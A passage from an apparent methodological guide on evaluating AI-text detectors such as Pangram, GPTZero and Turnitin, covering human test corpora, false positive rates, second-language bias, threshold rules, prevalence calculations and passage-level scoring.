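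Private archives avoid most of this. Isley and colleagues used essays that applicants had sent to a single admissions office, which is about as close to unpublished student writing as a large test can get. A university could also use its own old coursework, but if it checked those essays for copying with Turnitin, Turnitin already has them, and it trains its detector partly on what it calls "authentic academic writing". The 2020 group required that its original documents had never gone through a text-matching tool, and testers of detectors should do the same wherever possible. Privacy is another obstacle, and Karr and colleagues remind institutions to follow the relevant American and European privacy rules before sending students' work to outside services.

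The cut-off date also needs care. OpenAI released ChatGPT one day before the 2022 application deadline, and Isley and colleagues treat the 2022 essays as human-written. Yet the share of applicants with at least one essay that Pangram labelled "AI" or "Mixed" was 6.3% in 2020, 7.2% in 2021 and 11.9% in 2022. The rise is too large to be chance. The pool of applicants may have changed, since the programme suspended its test-score requirement in 2020 and 2021, or some applicants may already have been using earlier AI writing tools. A tester can avoid this uncertainty by using only texts written before 2020, when such tools were not yet common.

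Old files also need cleaning. When Isley and colleagues removed page headers, essay questions and stray formatting from their documents, 1,015 essays (2.7% of the total) got a different label, 865 of them changing from AI to non-AI. A tester who skipped this step might count false positives caused by a page header rather than by the essay itself.

Finally, today's students have read a great deal of AI prose and may have picked up some of its habits. A test on essays from 2019 can't show how a detector classifies human writing with those habits.

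In **supervised writing**, students write in a room, on computers without access to AI, while somebody watches. This is the only method that combines current writers with good evidence of authorship. But it produces exam prose, which is shorter and less polished than coursework, with few references and little revision. A detector may be more or less accurate on it than on an essay that took three weeks. In a study Schnell describes, Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test for American graduate schools. The detectors separated the human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly, but that result may not hold for a dissertation chapter.

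The methods have different weaknesses, so they work well together. Testers can use a large private archive to show that the false positive rate is low, and a smaller set of supervised texts to check whether it has risen among current students.

### Scientific abstracts from before and after ChatGPT

Published text from the last few years is the one source to rule out. Karr and colleagues' August 2026 study of abstracts shows why. They ran Pangram and GPTZero on the refined versions, the originals (306 from 2013–2015 and 336 from 2023–2025), and two other sets of Gemini's rewrites. The table shows the share of each set that each detector flagged.

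| Version | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Refined from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Refined with the article attached | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| Written anew from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |

Pangram flagged none of the 306 earlier abstracts, which puts the upper limit on its false positive rate just under 1%. But its flags on recent originals can't be called errors, because nobody knows which of those authors used a language model. Karr and colleagues therefore report a "flag rate" for the later period rather than a false positive rate. Treating the recent abstracts as human-written would have given Pangram a false positive rate of 15%, when the true figure may be well below 1%.

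Pangram flagged 2% of recent originals in chemistry, 10% in computer science, 24% in political science and 27% in theology. Karr and colleagues connect these differences with style, since long words and academic vocabulary go with higher scores, and they advise institutions to expect higher rates outside the sciences. But their older abstracts make it doubtful that style produced this many false positives. Neither detector flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–2015, so Pangram's rate on human-written theology from that period is unlikely to exceed 4%. Writing in theology can hardly have changed enough in ten years to explain a rise to 27% by itself. It is more likely that theologians are using AI more, perhaps partly to translate abstracts into English.

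Few of these were borderline cases. When the researchers raised the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of recent originals that Pangram flagged fell only from 15.8% to 14.9%.

The older abstracts had been public for about a decade, so either vendor may have trained its detector on them. The recent ones have had far less time to enter a training set. Some of the difference between 0% and 15% could therefore come from the detectors having trained on the older abstracts, and measuring how much would require texts from a private archive.

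The middle rows show how much AI-edited text in the human set could raise the apparent false positive rate, though Gemini's rewriting went beyond a grammar check. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses a study by Wang and colleagues with similar results. In that study, 97 to 100% of authors' original letters to a journal passed as human. After ChatGPT polished them, 75 to 85% were flagged, though only 15 to 25% were flagged with high confidence.

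Detector scores also depend on which model edited the text. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* reports that GPTZero gave an average AI probability of 56% to abstracts improved by Gemini 2.0 Pro, but only 20% to those improved by ChatGPT o1. A few AI-edited texts among the human ones could raise one detector's apparent false positive rate much more than another's. Such texts belong in the AI-assisted part of the grid, where the tester knows which model edited each text and how.

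### Writers who use a second language

An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the TOEFL essays, according to Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* (2023), and about 5% of the American ones. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

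The two groups differed in age, task and source as well as language. To isolate the effect of wording, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to give the second-language writers' TOEFL essays a more native-sounding vocabulary, and the average share flagged as AI-written dropped to about 12%. They also had it simplify the American essays, and the share flagged rose to 57%. This is strong evidence that those detectors were reacting to plain, predictable wording.

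The 61.3% is out of date as a measure of today's detectors, though. Most of the seven relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and Liang and colleagues called their samples relatively small. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum, so the researchers could not control who posted them or why. Later reviews have continued to use the number. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review concerned with medical students, reports a median false positive rate of 55.7% for non-native writers in six experiments, against 3.2% for native speakers. A university cannot use a median like this to judge the particular detector it is thinking of buying.

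Vendors responded with their own tests. Turnitin found no statistically significant bias against second-language writers in documents of at least 300 words, its minimum at the time. In shorter documents, the gap between second-language and native writers was larger, and the false positive rate was significantly above the company's 1% target. Turnitin also said it had deliberately included writing by second-language learners in its training data. However, Turnitin was testing its own product, and a test with too few documents can miss a real bias. Its finding about short documents is more convincing because it had no commercial reason to report it.

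Independent work partly supports the vendors. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native writers, and Jiang and colleagues found no such bias in their exam essays. The test by Isley and colleagues is again the most useful for a university because it used commercial detectors and real applicants' private writing. They found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had submitted English test scores.

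Over all six cycles, 1,580 applicants reported a language test score. Even if all of them had applied before ChatGPT, GPTZero's average rate of 0.8% per applicant would yield only about a dozen false flags in this group. That is enough data to rule out a false positive rate anywhere near 61%, but not one twice as high as for native speakers.

### One set of manuscripts, thirteen detectors

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, August 2026) is a much larger study of non-native academic writing. The researchers obtained 135,389 documents and their edited versions from Wordvice, a company that employs native speakers to edit English manuscripts. One of the three researchers works there. About 105,000 of the documents dated from 2018 to 2022, and the researchers counted any flag on these as a false positive. They ran 13 freely available detectors, ten of which appear below.

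| Detector | Original manuscripts flagged | After professional editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa (OpenAI's GPT-2 detector) | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| DiVeye | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The false positive rate on the same manuscripts ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. Because the products differ this much, it makes little sense to ask whether AI detectors as a group are biased against non-native writers.

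The extreme false-positive rates may partly reflect the choice of cut-off. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and set the cut-off at 0.5 without first checking where human writing falls on that scale. The log-rank method, which measures how high each word ranks in a model's list of likely next words, gave the average human manuscript a score of 0.98. A cut-off of 0.5 was therefore bound to flag almost every human manuscript. The same method could have a far lower false-positive rate with a cut-off adjusted to human academic writing.

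The 93% for OpenAI's detector is even stranger. Chambers and Kelley ran OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on 59,947 Reddit posts, and it flagged 1.7% of them. The genres are very different, and the two teams may have used different sizes of the model. But a tester who read the detector's scale backwards could also get a gap like this. Running a dozen texts of known origin through each detector before the main test would expose such a mistake.

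The study included no AI-written text, so its low false positive rates don't show that the detectors can tell human writing from AI writing. A detector that never flags anything also has a false positive rate of zero, as Content at Scale showed in 2023. The paper also prints a second set of rates for the same period, which doesn't match the first for several detectors. In the second set, RADAR's rate is 75.8% and MAGE's is 21.9%. All the writers were non-native speakers, so the study can't show whether native speakers would be flagged less often.

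It does show the effect of editing well, because a human editor changed the wording while the author and content stayed the same. MAGE flagged fewer than half as many manuscripts after editing, whereas Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ flagged more. Professional editing, which many journals advise, may therefore make a researcher less likely to be falsely flagged by one detector and more likely to be falsely flagged by another. Testers should ask contributors whether anybody edited their text, and keep edited and unedited texts apart.

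None of the 13 detectors was a commercial product of the kind universities buy. The results from Isley and colleagues are a better guide to those products.

### How many writers from each group

Besides language background, autism may also affect false positive rates. Several autistic writers have reported false accusations, and Chambers and Kelley tested whether a detector flags autistic people's writing at a different rate. They compared posts from Reddit forums for autistic people with posts from general forums. The detector flagged 1.9% of the first group and 1.5% of the second. When they cut the longer posts to exactly 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. Nobody had verified who was autistic, some of the posts were recent enough to include AI text, and the detector dated from 2019. The result therefore doesn't show how current products perform, but it is a reason to test them on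 autistic people's writing.

To have an 80% chance of finding a difference between false positive rates of 1.5% and 1.9%, a tester needs about 16,000 texts in each group. A difference between 1% and 3% takes about 760 per group, and one between 1% and 5% about 280. Most institutions will be able to find only large differences. They should publish the number of texts in each group so that readers don't treat finding no difference in a small sample as proof of fairness.

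The tester also has to know which writers are native English speakers. Du and Koga criticise treating an American address as a sign that an author is a native speaker, since many researchers at American institutions grew up speaking another language. The tester can ask current students what their first language is. For archived texts, a language test score on file is better evidence than nationality.

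The human half of the test could then look like this:

| Part of the test | Source | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Old coursework | One essay each by 3,000 students, written before 2020 and never public, at least 800 of them by second-language writers | 3,000 |
| Supervised writing | One text each by 300 current students | 300 |
| Short versions | 300 of the old essays, cut to about 150 words | 300 |
| Human drafts | The 60 drafts behind the AI-assisted texts, before any AI touched them | 60 |
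| Comparison for mixed text | The person's version of each of the 10 outlines | 10 |
| Total | | 3,670 |

Five detectors would need 18,350 runs, over five times as many as for the AI half, so this is practical only with bulk upload or a direct connection to the software. The short versions need a separate false positive rate because they add no new writers and because Turnitin found more false flags on short texts, as did Chambers and Kelley. A university without a usable archive could start with the 300 supervised texts. If a detector flagged none of them, the university could say that the detector's false positive rate on such writing is probably below 1%, but not that it is below 0.1%.

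## Turning detector outputs into comparable scores

Some detectors return a number between 0 and 1, others return one of three labels, and GPTZero adds a confidence level to its label. Before comparing detectors, the tester has to classify each result as flagged or not flagged and then summarise the flags. The choices made in either step can change which detector ranks highest.

### Why one average is not enough

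The 2020 test of plagiarism software scored tools from 0 to 5 by how much of the known copying they found. Raters can't grade an AI-text detector this way because its score doesn't measure how much AI text it found. A score of 0.6, for example, doesn't mean that the detector found 60% of the AI text in an essay.

Averaging is a bigger problem because it hides which kind of error a detector makes. Suppose two detectors each check 100 AI-written and 100 human-written essays. The first misses ten AI essays and flags no human ones, while the second catches every AI essay but flags ten human ones. Both are 95% accurate, but ten students get away with using AI under the first detector, while ten may have to defend essays they wrote themselves under the second.

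Accuracy also depends on the mix of documents, as Content at Scale's 33% in 2023 showed. The tester should therefore report the false positive and false negative rates separately, for each kind of text. Both rates depend on the threshold, so the tester also has to decide how to set it.

### Four ways to set a threshold

| Rule | Where the threshold comes from | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Default label | The vendor | Detectors whose vendor chose the balance of errors that the tester prefers |
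| Fixed threshold | One number for all detectors, often 0.5 | Detectors whose scores happen to divide at that number |
| Tuned threshold | The value that works best on the test texts | Every detector, but most of all one that needs a different threshold for each genre |
| Policy cap | The highest false positive rate the institution accepts | Detectors that give human texts finely graded scores |

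Default labels are what a teacher will see, so a university that can't change the settings should start with them. They are less useful for comparing the underlying software, because one vendor may accept more false positives than another to catch more AI text. Some free detectors have no default. *CrisisFake* used a default only if the developers had published one for the exact configuration, so it did not apply the threshold for one version of Binoculars to the others. It also set thresholds on a separate collection of 6,000 texts. If a detector does badly at its default but well at the new threshold, the problem is the default threshold. If it does badly at both, its scores don't separate human from AI text.

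A fixed threshold looks fair but assumes that 0.5 means the same thing on every scale. Tuning removes this assumption. A common method picks the threshold with the largest value of:

J = share of AI texts caught − share of human texts flagged

J weights the false positive and false negative rates equally. Few universities would agree with that weighting, since a wrong accusation usually does more harm than a missed AI-written essay.

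With a policy cap, the institution first sets the highest false positive rate it will accept, say 0.5%. The tester then adjusts each detector's threshold to stay within the cap and compares how much AI text the detectors miss. Chicago Booth Review's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* adds that the institution should also check whether this miss rate is acceptable.

### One collection, several rankings

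Jabarian and Imas, with funding from their university and a Google research programme, applied three of these rules to the same texts. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each generated 1,992 passages to match them in topic and length. In the table, RoBERTa is the free classifier trained on GPT-2 output.

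Each cell below gives the false positive rate, then the lowest and highest miss rates across the four models. The figures for tuned thresholds are averages of the published rates for each genre.

| Detector | Fixed at 0.5 | Tuned by genre | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0%; 1.3–2.7% | 0.1%; 0.1–0.3% | 0.5%; 0.1–0.4% | 1.0%; 0.1–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1%; 2.7–37% | 0.5%; 0.1–0.8% | 0.55%; 0.8–23% | 1.0%; 0.4–14% |
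| GPTZero | 0.7%; 0.3–2.9% | 0.7%; 0.2–2.9% | 0%; 100% | 0.7%; 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95%; 0.5–1.8% | 57%; 7–21% | 0.5%; over 99% | 1.0%; over 99% |

Pangram did well under every rule, but second place depended on the rule. Originality.ai missed far more AI text than GPTZero at a fixed threshold, but it missed less at tuned thresholds and much less under the 0.5% cap, where GPTZero missed all of it.

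GPTZero missed 100% of the AI text because the only threshold that met the 0.5% cap on false positives was one at which it flagged nothing. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, it flagged 0.71% of the human passages (about 14 of 1,992), so those passages must have scored above 0.9, where most of the AI text was. With a cap of 0.8%, it would have missed between 0.2% and 2.9% of each model's passages, so the 100% does not mean that it can't recognise AI text. The test also can't show that GPTZero's true false-positive rate exceeds 0.5%, because 14 flags are consistent with a rate anywhere from 0.4% to 1.2%.

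Jabarian and Imas conclude that only Pangram meets a strict cap and still detects AI text. That fairly describes their sample, and Pangram's lead is large. But a university shouldn't rule out a detector for narrowly missing a cap in one test, especially if the vendor offers another way to make it stricter, such as GPTZero's confidence levels.

Originality.ai's results show how much tuning thresholds can improve a detector's apparent accuracy. Its false positive rate was about 0.5% both with tuned thresholds and under the 0.5% cap, but it missed at most 0.8% of any model's passages with tuned thresholds and up to 23% under the cap. The cap used one threshold for all genres, whereas the tuned threshold was 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés. To set such thresholds, a user would have to know the genre and have a collection of texts with known authors. The researchers may even have tuned them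 separately for each AI model, though a teacher wouldn't know in advance which model a student had used. Pangram's tuned false positive rate on the 300 news articles is 0.08%, which is a quarter of an article and looks like an average over four thresholds.

The study's strictest cap, 0.01%, was too strict for a sample of 1,992 passages, because a single flag is already a rate of 0.05%. Three of the four detectors have exactly that rate under the 0.01% cap.

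RoBERTa flagged 95% of the human passages at a threshold of 0.5, close to the 93% that Park and colleagues got from the same kind of detector. The reason could again be that the scale was read backwards. If so, RoBERTa actually flagged about 5% of the human passages and less than 2% of the AI text, so it would be useless either way.

The collection has other weaknesses. Half the passages come from novels, so the overall rates reflect long literary prose more than any other kind of writing. At least one AI passage is a refusal. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a counterpart to a short blog post that joked about short people, and offered to help with other wordplay. Detectors can easily recognise refusals, so testers should remove them.

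Passages under 50 words were harder for the detectors. GPTZero missed 44% of the short news passages that Claude Opus 4 wrote, though the published fractions suggest there were only nine such passages. Originality.ai returned an error for some very short passages, so the researchers left it out of this comparison. Rewriting the AI passages with StealthGPT had a larger effect. GPTZero then missed between 26% and 77% of them, depending on the genre and model, while Originality.ai missed between 2% and 21% and Pangram missed no more than 5%.

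Jabarian and Imas also compared prices, dividing the fee for checking a passage by the share of AI passages caught. On average, catching an AI passage cost 2.3 cents with Pangram, 4.2 with Originality.ai and 5.8 with GPTZero. This calculation assumes that every passage checked is AI-written. If only one in ten is, a university pays for ten checks for every AI passage, so catching one with Pangram costs about 23 cents.

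They advise schools to set a strict cap, because a cautious detector is unlikely to flag a student who used AI only to correct grammar. They tested no AI-assisted text, so their data can't confirm this. A cap also limits flags only on the kind of text used to set it. Pangram would have met any cap on the older abstracts that Karr and colleagues used, but it flagged 64% of those abstracts after Gemini refined them. A university that allows AI polishing needs a separate cap for polished text.

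### Setting the threshold on separate texts

A tester who chooses a threshold and measures its false positive rate on the same essays will get a rate that is too low, because the threshold is fitted to chance features of those essays. Setting the threshold on one group of texts and measuring the rate on another avoids this problem.

*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) gives a simple recipe that needs only human texts:

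1. Run the detector on m human texts and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Multiply m by the cap and round down to get k, the number of false positives allowed.
3. Flag a new text only if its score is higher than the one in position m − k.

With 1,000 essays and a cap of 0.5%, k is 5 and the threshold is the 995th score, so at most five essays exceed it. But on new essays of exactly the same kind, the expected false positive rate is 6 in 1,001, or 0.6%, and the actual rate could range from 0.2% to 1.2% by chance. A tester who wants the expected rate to be within the cap should use the 996th score.

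More essays narrow this range. *IdeaLens* (2026), a study of AI ideas in long texts, set its thresholds on 80,000 human documents, and only at false-positive rates that should yield at least 25 false positives. By that standard, a false-positive cap of 1% requires 2,500 human texts and a cap of 0.5% requires 5,000, so an archive of 3,000 student essays is too small to set and then test a threshold at 0.5%.

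A university that plans to use the vendor's labels has no threshold to choose, so it can use all 3,000 essays to measure false positives. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* took this approach with its commercial detector, and set thresholds for its own detectors on abstracts not used to train any of them. If the university wants its own threshold, it could use 1,000 essays to set one that caps false positives at 1%, then test it on the other 2,000. Up to 12 flags among those 2,000 would support a claim that the false positive rate is below 1%.

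Separate texts are not enough if they are the wrong kind. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* set a free version of Pangram to flag 1% of human English text from a benchmark. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that combined English with another language. Many of these pages came from the same websites, so the detector may have reacted to page templates rather than to the writing. (The commercial Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period.)

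Other thresholds have stayed closer to their target false positive rates. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) set their own detector's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on one benchmark, and the highest rate in their three tests was 6.95%.

The right threshold also depends on the length of the text. In *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), each detector's threshold was meant to flag 5% of human texts with 200 tokens. On human texts with 10 tokens, Binoculars flagged 29%, while a simple average of log probabilities flagged only 1%. Setting a threshold for each length brought the average false positive rate back to 5%, but none of the three detectors caught 80% of the AI texts at any length up to 200 tokens.

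### What to do with "mixed"

Labels can also involve a hidden threshold. Isley and colleagues calculated how many admissions essays GPTZero and Pangram would flag under different interpretations of the detectors' labels. They counted flags in the first three columns as false positives.

| What counts as a flag | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 29.4% |
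| GPTZero: "AI", any confidence | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "Mixed", high confidence | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 44.9% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "Mixed", any confidence | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 53.7% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 23.2% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "Mixed" | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 34.5% |

Counting "Mixed" as a flag and accepting any level of confidence raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold in 2020 and 2021, and about fivefold in 2022. Most of the increase came from counting "Mixed". The share of applicants with at least one wrongly flagged essay rose to between 4.7% and 6.8%.

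Isley and colleagues accepted only labels that wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of applicants on average. The two that passed were GPTZero's high-confidence "AI" label, at 0.8%, and Pangram's "AI" label, at 0.3%. This limit amounts to a policy cap per applicant, and it works for products that give labels rather than adjustable scores. The results also show that GPTZero can be stricter than it was in the Chicago test, since it gave its high-confidence "AI" label to fewer than 0.5% of essays in every year before ChatGPT.

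The looser reading was still useful to this programme, which banned generative AI altogether. In 2025, the looser reading raised the share of essays that GPTZero flagged from 29% to 54%. If the false positive rate was still between 1% and 2%, nearly all the extra flags were on essays in which AI had played some part.

Whether or not the tester counts "mixed" as a detection, the same rule has to apply to human and AI texts. The study of model turnover counted "mixed" as a success when the text was an AI rewrite and as a false positive when it was a human abstract. Counting it only for AI texts would make any detector look better than it is. Since institutions have different rules, the tester should publish two sets of scores, one counting only "AI" as a detection and the other counting either "AI" or "mixed".

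### From error rates to wrong flags

The share of flags that are wrong depends on how common AI-written text is among an institution's submissions, so the tester has to calculate that share for the institution rather than take it directly from the test results.

Take 10,000 essays and a detector that catches 90% of AI-written essays and flags 1% of human-written ones:

| Prevalence | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
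|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 of 5,000 | 50 of 5,000 | 1% |
| 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 52% |

In the last row, slightly fewer than half of the flags would be correct. Lowering the false positive rate helps most when AI use is rare. At 1% prevalence, a false positive rate of 0.1% would leave about 10 wrong flags alongside the 90 correct ones, provided the stricter threshold still caught 90% of the AI essays.

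Nobody at the university knows the prevalence, but the tester can estimate it from the share of essays flagged:

prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (share of AI essays caught − false positive rate)

If the detector in the example flags 990 of 10,000 essays, the estimated prevalence is (9.9% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 10%. If it flags 189, the estimate is 1%. When prevalence is this low, a small error in the false positive rate changes the estimate a lot. If the false positive rate were actually 1.5% instead of 1%, the estimate for 189 flags would be 0.4%.

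*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* applies the same idea to five million web pages, using a statistical model that lets the error rates vary by language, length and type of site. Without this correction, its main detector would have found a lot of AI text on the web before 2022, when there was hardly any.

### Scoring passages in mixed documents

A document-level flag says little about an essay in which a student wrote 15 paragraphs and a model wrote 10. If the detector highlights passages, the tester can compare them with the record of who wrote what. Researchers on text matching solved much of this problem years ago for PAN, a series of workshops and competitions on detecting plagiarism. Potthast, Stein and colleagues (2010), in *An Evaluation Framework for Plagiarism Detection*, defined three measures that carry over to AI text once the source document is left out:

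- Precision = correctly marked text ÷ all marked text
- Recall = correctly marked text ÷ all text that should be marked
- Granularity = average number of separate detections for each passage found

They count characters rather than passages, so a detection that covers half a passage earns half the credit. Granularity is 1 if the tool reports each passage as one piece, and higher if it breaks passages up. Potthast and colleagues introduced it because commercial text-matching tools often reported one copied passage as several fragments, which the user then had to put together. Their overall score, called plagdet, is:

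plagdet = F1 ÷ log₂(1 + granularity)

F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If granularity is 1, the divisor is 1 and the score equals F1.

For a worked case, take a 2,500-word essay in which a student wrote the first 1,500 words and a model the last 1,000. (Counting words instead of characters keeps the numbers simple.)

| What the detector marks | Precision | Recall | Granularity | plagdet |
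|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words 1,401–2,400, as one passage | 90% | 90% | 1 | 0.90 |
| Words 1,401–1,900 and 1,901–2,400, as two passages | 90% | 90% | 2 | 0.57 |
| The whole essay, as one passage | 40% | 100% | 1 | 0.57 |

The detector marks the same words in the first two rows, so the teacher would see the same highlighting. But the score drops from 0.90 to 0.57 because the detector reports two neighbouring passages in the second row instead of one. The third row scores slightly higher than the second (0.571 against 0.568), even though the detector marks all 1,500 of the student's own words in the third row and 100 of them in the second.

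That ranking makes no sense for accusations of AI use. The penalty for fragments suits text matching, where each fragment may be a separate link to check, but many AI-text detectors divide a document into windows for purely technical reasons. The tester should join neighbouring marked windows before counting, and report precision, recall and granularity separately. For wholly human documents, the tester should also report the share of words that the detector marks, because recall cannot be calculated without AI text.

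PAN still uses the measure, and it can affect a competition's results. PAN's *Generative Plagiarism Detection* describes a 2026 task in which software had to find reused passages that language models had paraphrased. On the version of the measure that counts all text together, the winning team scored 0.49 and the runner-up 0.42. Their F1 scores were about 0.49 and 0.48, so most of the gap came from granularity, which was 1.00 for the winner and 1.21 for the runner-up.

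Newer work on mixed text measures overlap instead. *DAMASHA* (2025) divides the number of words that a marked passage shares with the true AI passage by the number in either, and counts the AI passage as found if the result reaches a set threshold. In the worked case, the overlap is 0.82 for the first detector, 0.50 for the better of the second detector's two passages, and 0.40 for the detector that marks everything, which is a more sensible order. *LLMTrace* also records two opposite mistakes, breaking one AI passage into pieces and merging two AI passages across a short human one. The second is worse for a student because it attributes the student's own sentences to a machine.

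### When two detectors agree

Ground truth takes a lot of work to establish, so researchers sometimes check one detector against another instead. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used Pangram to label 186,507 newspaper articles. As a check, they ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled as human-written, counting GPTZero's "mixed" label as AI.

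| | GPTZero: human | GPTZero: AI or mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: human | 490 | 10 |
| Pangram: AI | 108 | 392 |

The detectors agreed on 882 articles, or 88.2%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Because Pangram's labels were split evenly, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (0.882 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.764. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

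Neither figure measures accuracy, because nobody knew who had written the articles. Two copies of the same detector would always agree and have a kappa of 1, however often they were wrong. Different detectors can also make the same mistakes if they were trained on similar examples or react to the same stock phrases.

The cases where the detectors disagree are more informative. If every article is either human or AI, at least one detector must be wrong on each of the 118 articles where they differ. The less accurate detector therefore has an error rate of at least 5.9% on this sample, but the table doesn't show which detector that is. Russell and colleagues suggest that the detectors disagree on many of the 108 articles in the lower left cell because they treat mixed writing differently. This is plausible but can't be checked without a record of how the articles were written.

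The 88.2% also depends on the sample. In the full collection, Pangram labelled about 91% of articles as human and 5% as AI-generated, with the rest mixed. At those proportions, excluding the mixed articles, the same two detectors would agree on about 97% of articles, but Pangram would label as human about 30% of the articles GPTZero flagged.

Agreement can still be useful evidence if the tester first measures how often the detectors make the same mistakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* measured this for Binoculars and the free Pangram model on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. For this pair, two flags on a page are therefore much stronger evidence than one. Their misses on AI text overlapped somewhat, so two "human" results are weaker evidence than they seem.

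The overlap was far greater between Pangram's free and commercial models. On one benchmark, the commercial model missed 36% of the AI texts that the free model missed, but only 4% of those the free model caught. A university that wants a second opinion should therefore choose a detector from another developer, preferably one that works differently, and count the errors the two detectors share on its own texts of known origin.

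## Whether a user can understand and check a detector's report

Error rates describe a detector's performance over thousands of documents, but a teacher must decide what to do from the report on one essay. If the report is misleading, even an accurate detector can lead to a wrong accusation. The 2020 group gave more than half of its usability points to the presentation of results for much the same reason, and most of its 23 criteria still apply.

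### Sorting the 2020 criteria

| 2020 criteria | Number | Use for detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk upload, no compulsory details, original file names, one interface language, long documents | 5 | Unchanged |
| Downloadable reports, saved results, original formatting, page numbers | 4 | Unchanged |
| Stated price, free trial, connections to learning platforms (two criteria), telephone support, support in English, correct English, no outside advertising | 8 | Unchanged |
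| No word limit | 1 | New form: a stated minimum as well as a maximum |
| Highlighting, online and in the download | 2 | New form: visible limits of each scored block |
| Text and source side by side, online and in the download | 2 | No counterpart |
| Report not spoiled by false positives | 1 | Replaced by a measured false positive rate |

The 17 unchanged criteria are worth 30 of the 47 points under the 2020 weights, which is enough for the "partially useful" category. A detector could earn all 30 even if no user could work out what its score meant. Testers should therefore publish the result for each criterion rather than a total.

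A word limit on a text-matching tool is mainly a nuisance, because the user can split an essay and check the parts separately. Splitting is riskier with a detector, because it leaves less text to analyze in each part. Most detectors have a recommended minimum number of words or characters, as Chambers and Kelley note, because results on shorter texts are unreliable.

A text-matching report highlights a sentence that matches text in another source. In a detector's report, a sentence may be highlighted because it scored above the threshold itself or because it belongs to a 300-word block that did. A teacher who doesn't know that highlighting can mean either may question a student about a sentence that the detector never scored separately.

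Four tools in the 2020 test showed the essay and its source side by side online. Foltýnek and colleagues valued this view because students may take a decision to court, where the evidence has to be clear. A detector has no source to show beside the essay. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) proposes a detector that points to specific evidence in the text. It gives the example of the US Constitution, which a detector had wrongly flagged. Users might have forgiven the error if the report had explained that the software had been trained on the text. Such explanations help a teacher reject a bad flag, but they are weaker evidence than a source, because the teacher can confirm that a stock phrase is in the essay but not that a model put it there.

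### What "98% AI-generated" could mean

Schnell imagines a teacher who pastes a fluent, orderly biology essay into a detector and gets the result "98% AI-generated". The number could be any of the following:

- the probability that a language model wrote the essay
- the probability that the student used AI at some point
- the share of the text that looks AI-written
- the essay's position in a reference collection, if it looks more AI-like than 98% of the texts there
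- a model's raw score, rescaled to look like a probability

Turnitin's percentage is the share of sentences it flags as AI-written. Pangram's, in the version that the conference NeurIPS used in 2026, is the share of text windows it flags. Neither percentage measures how certain the detector is, although most readers will assume that it does.

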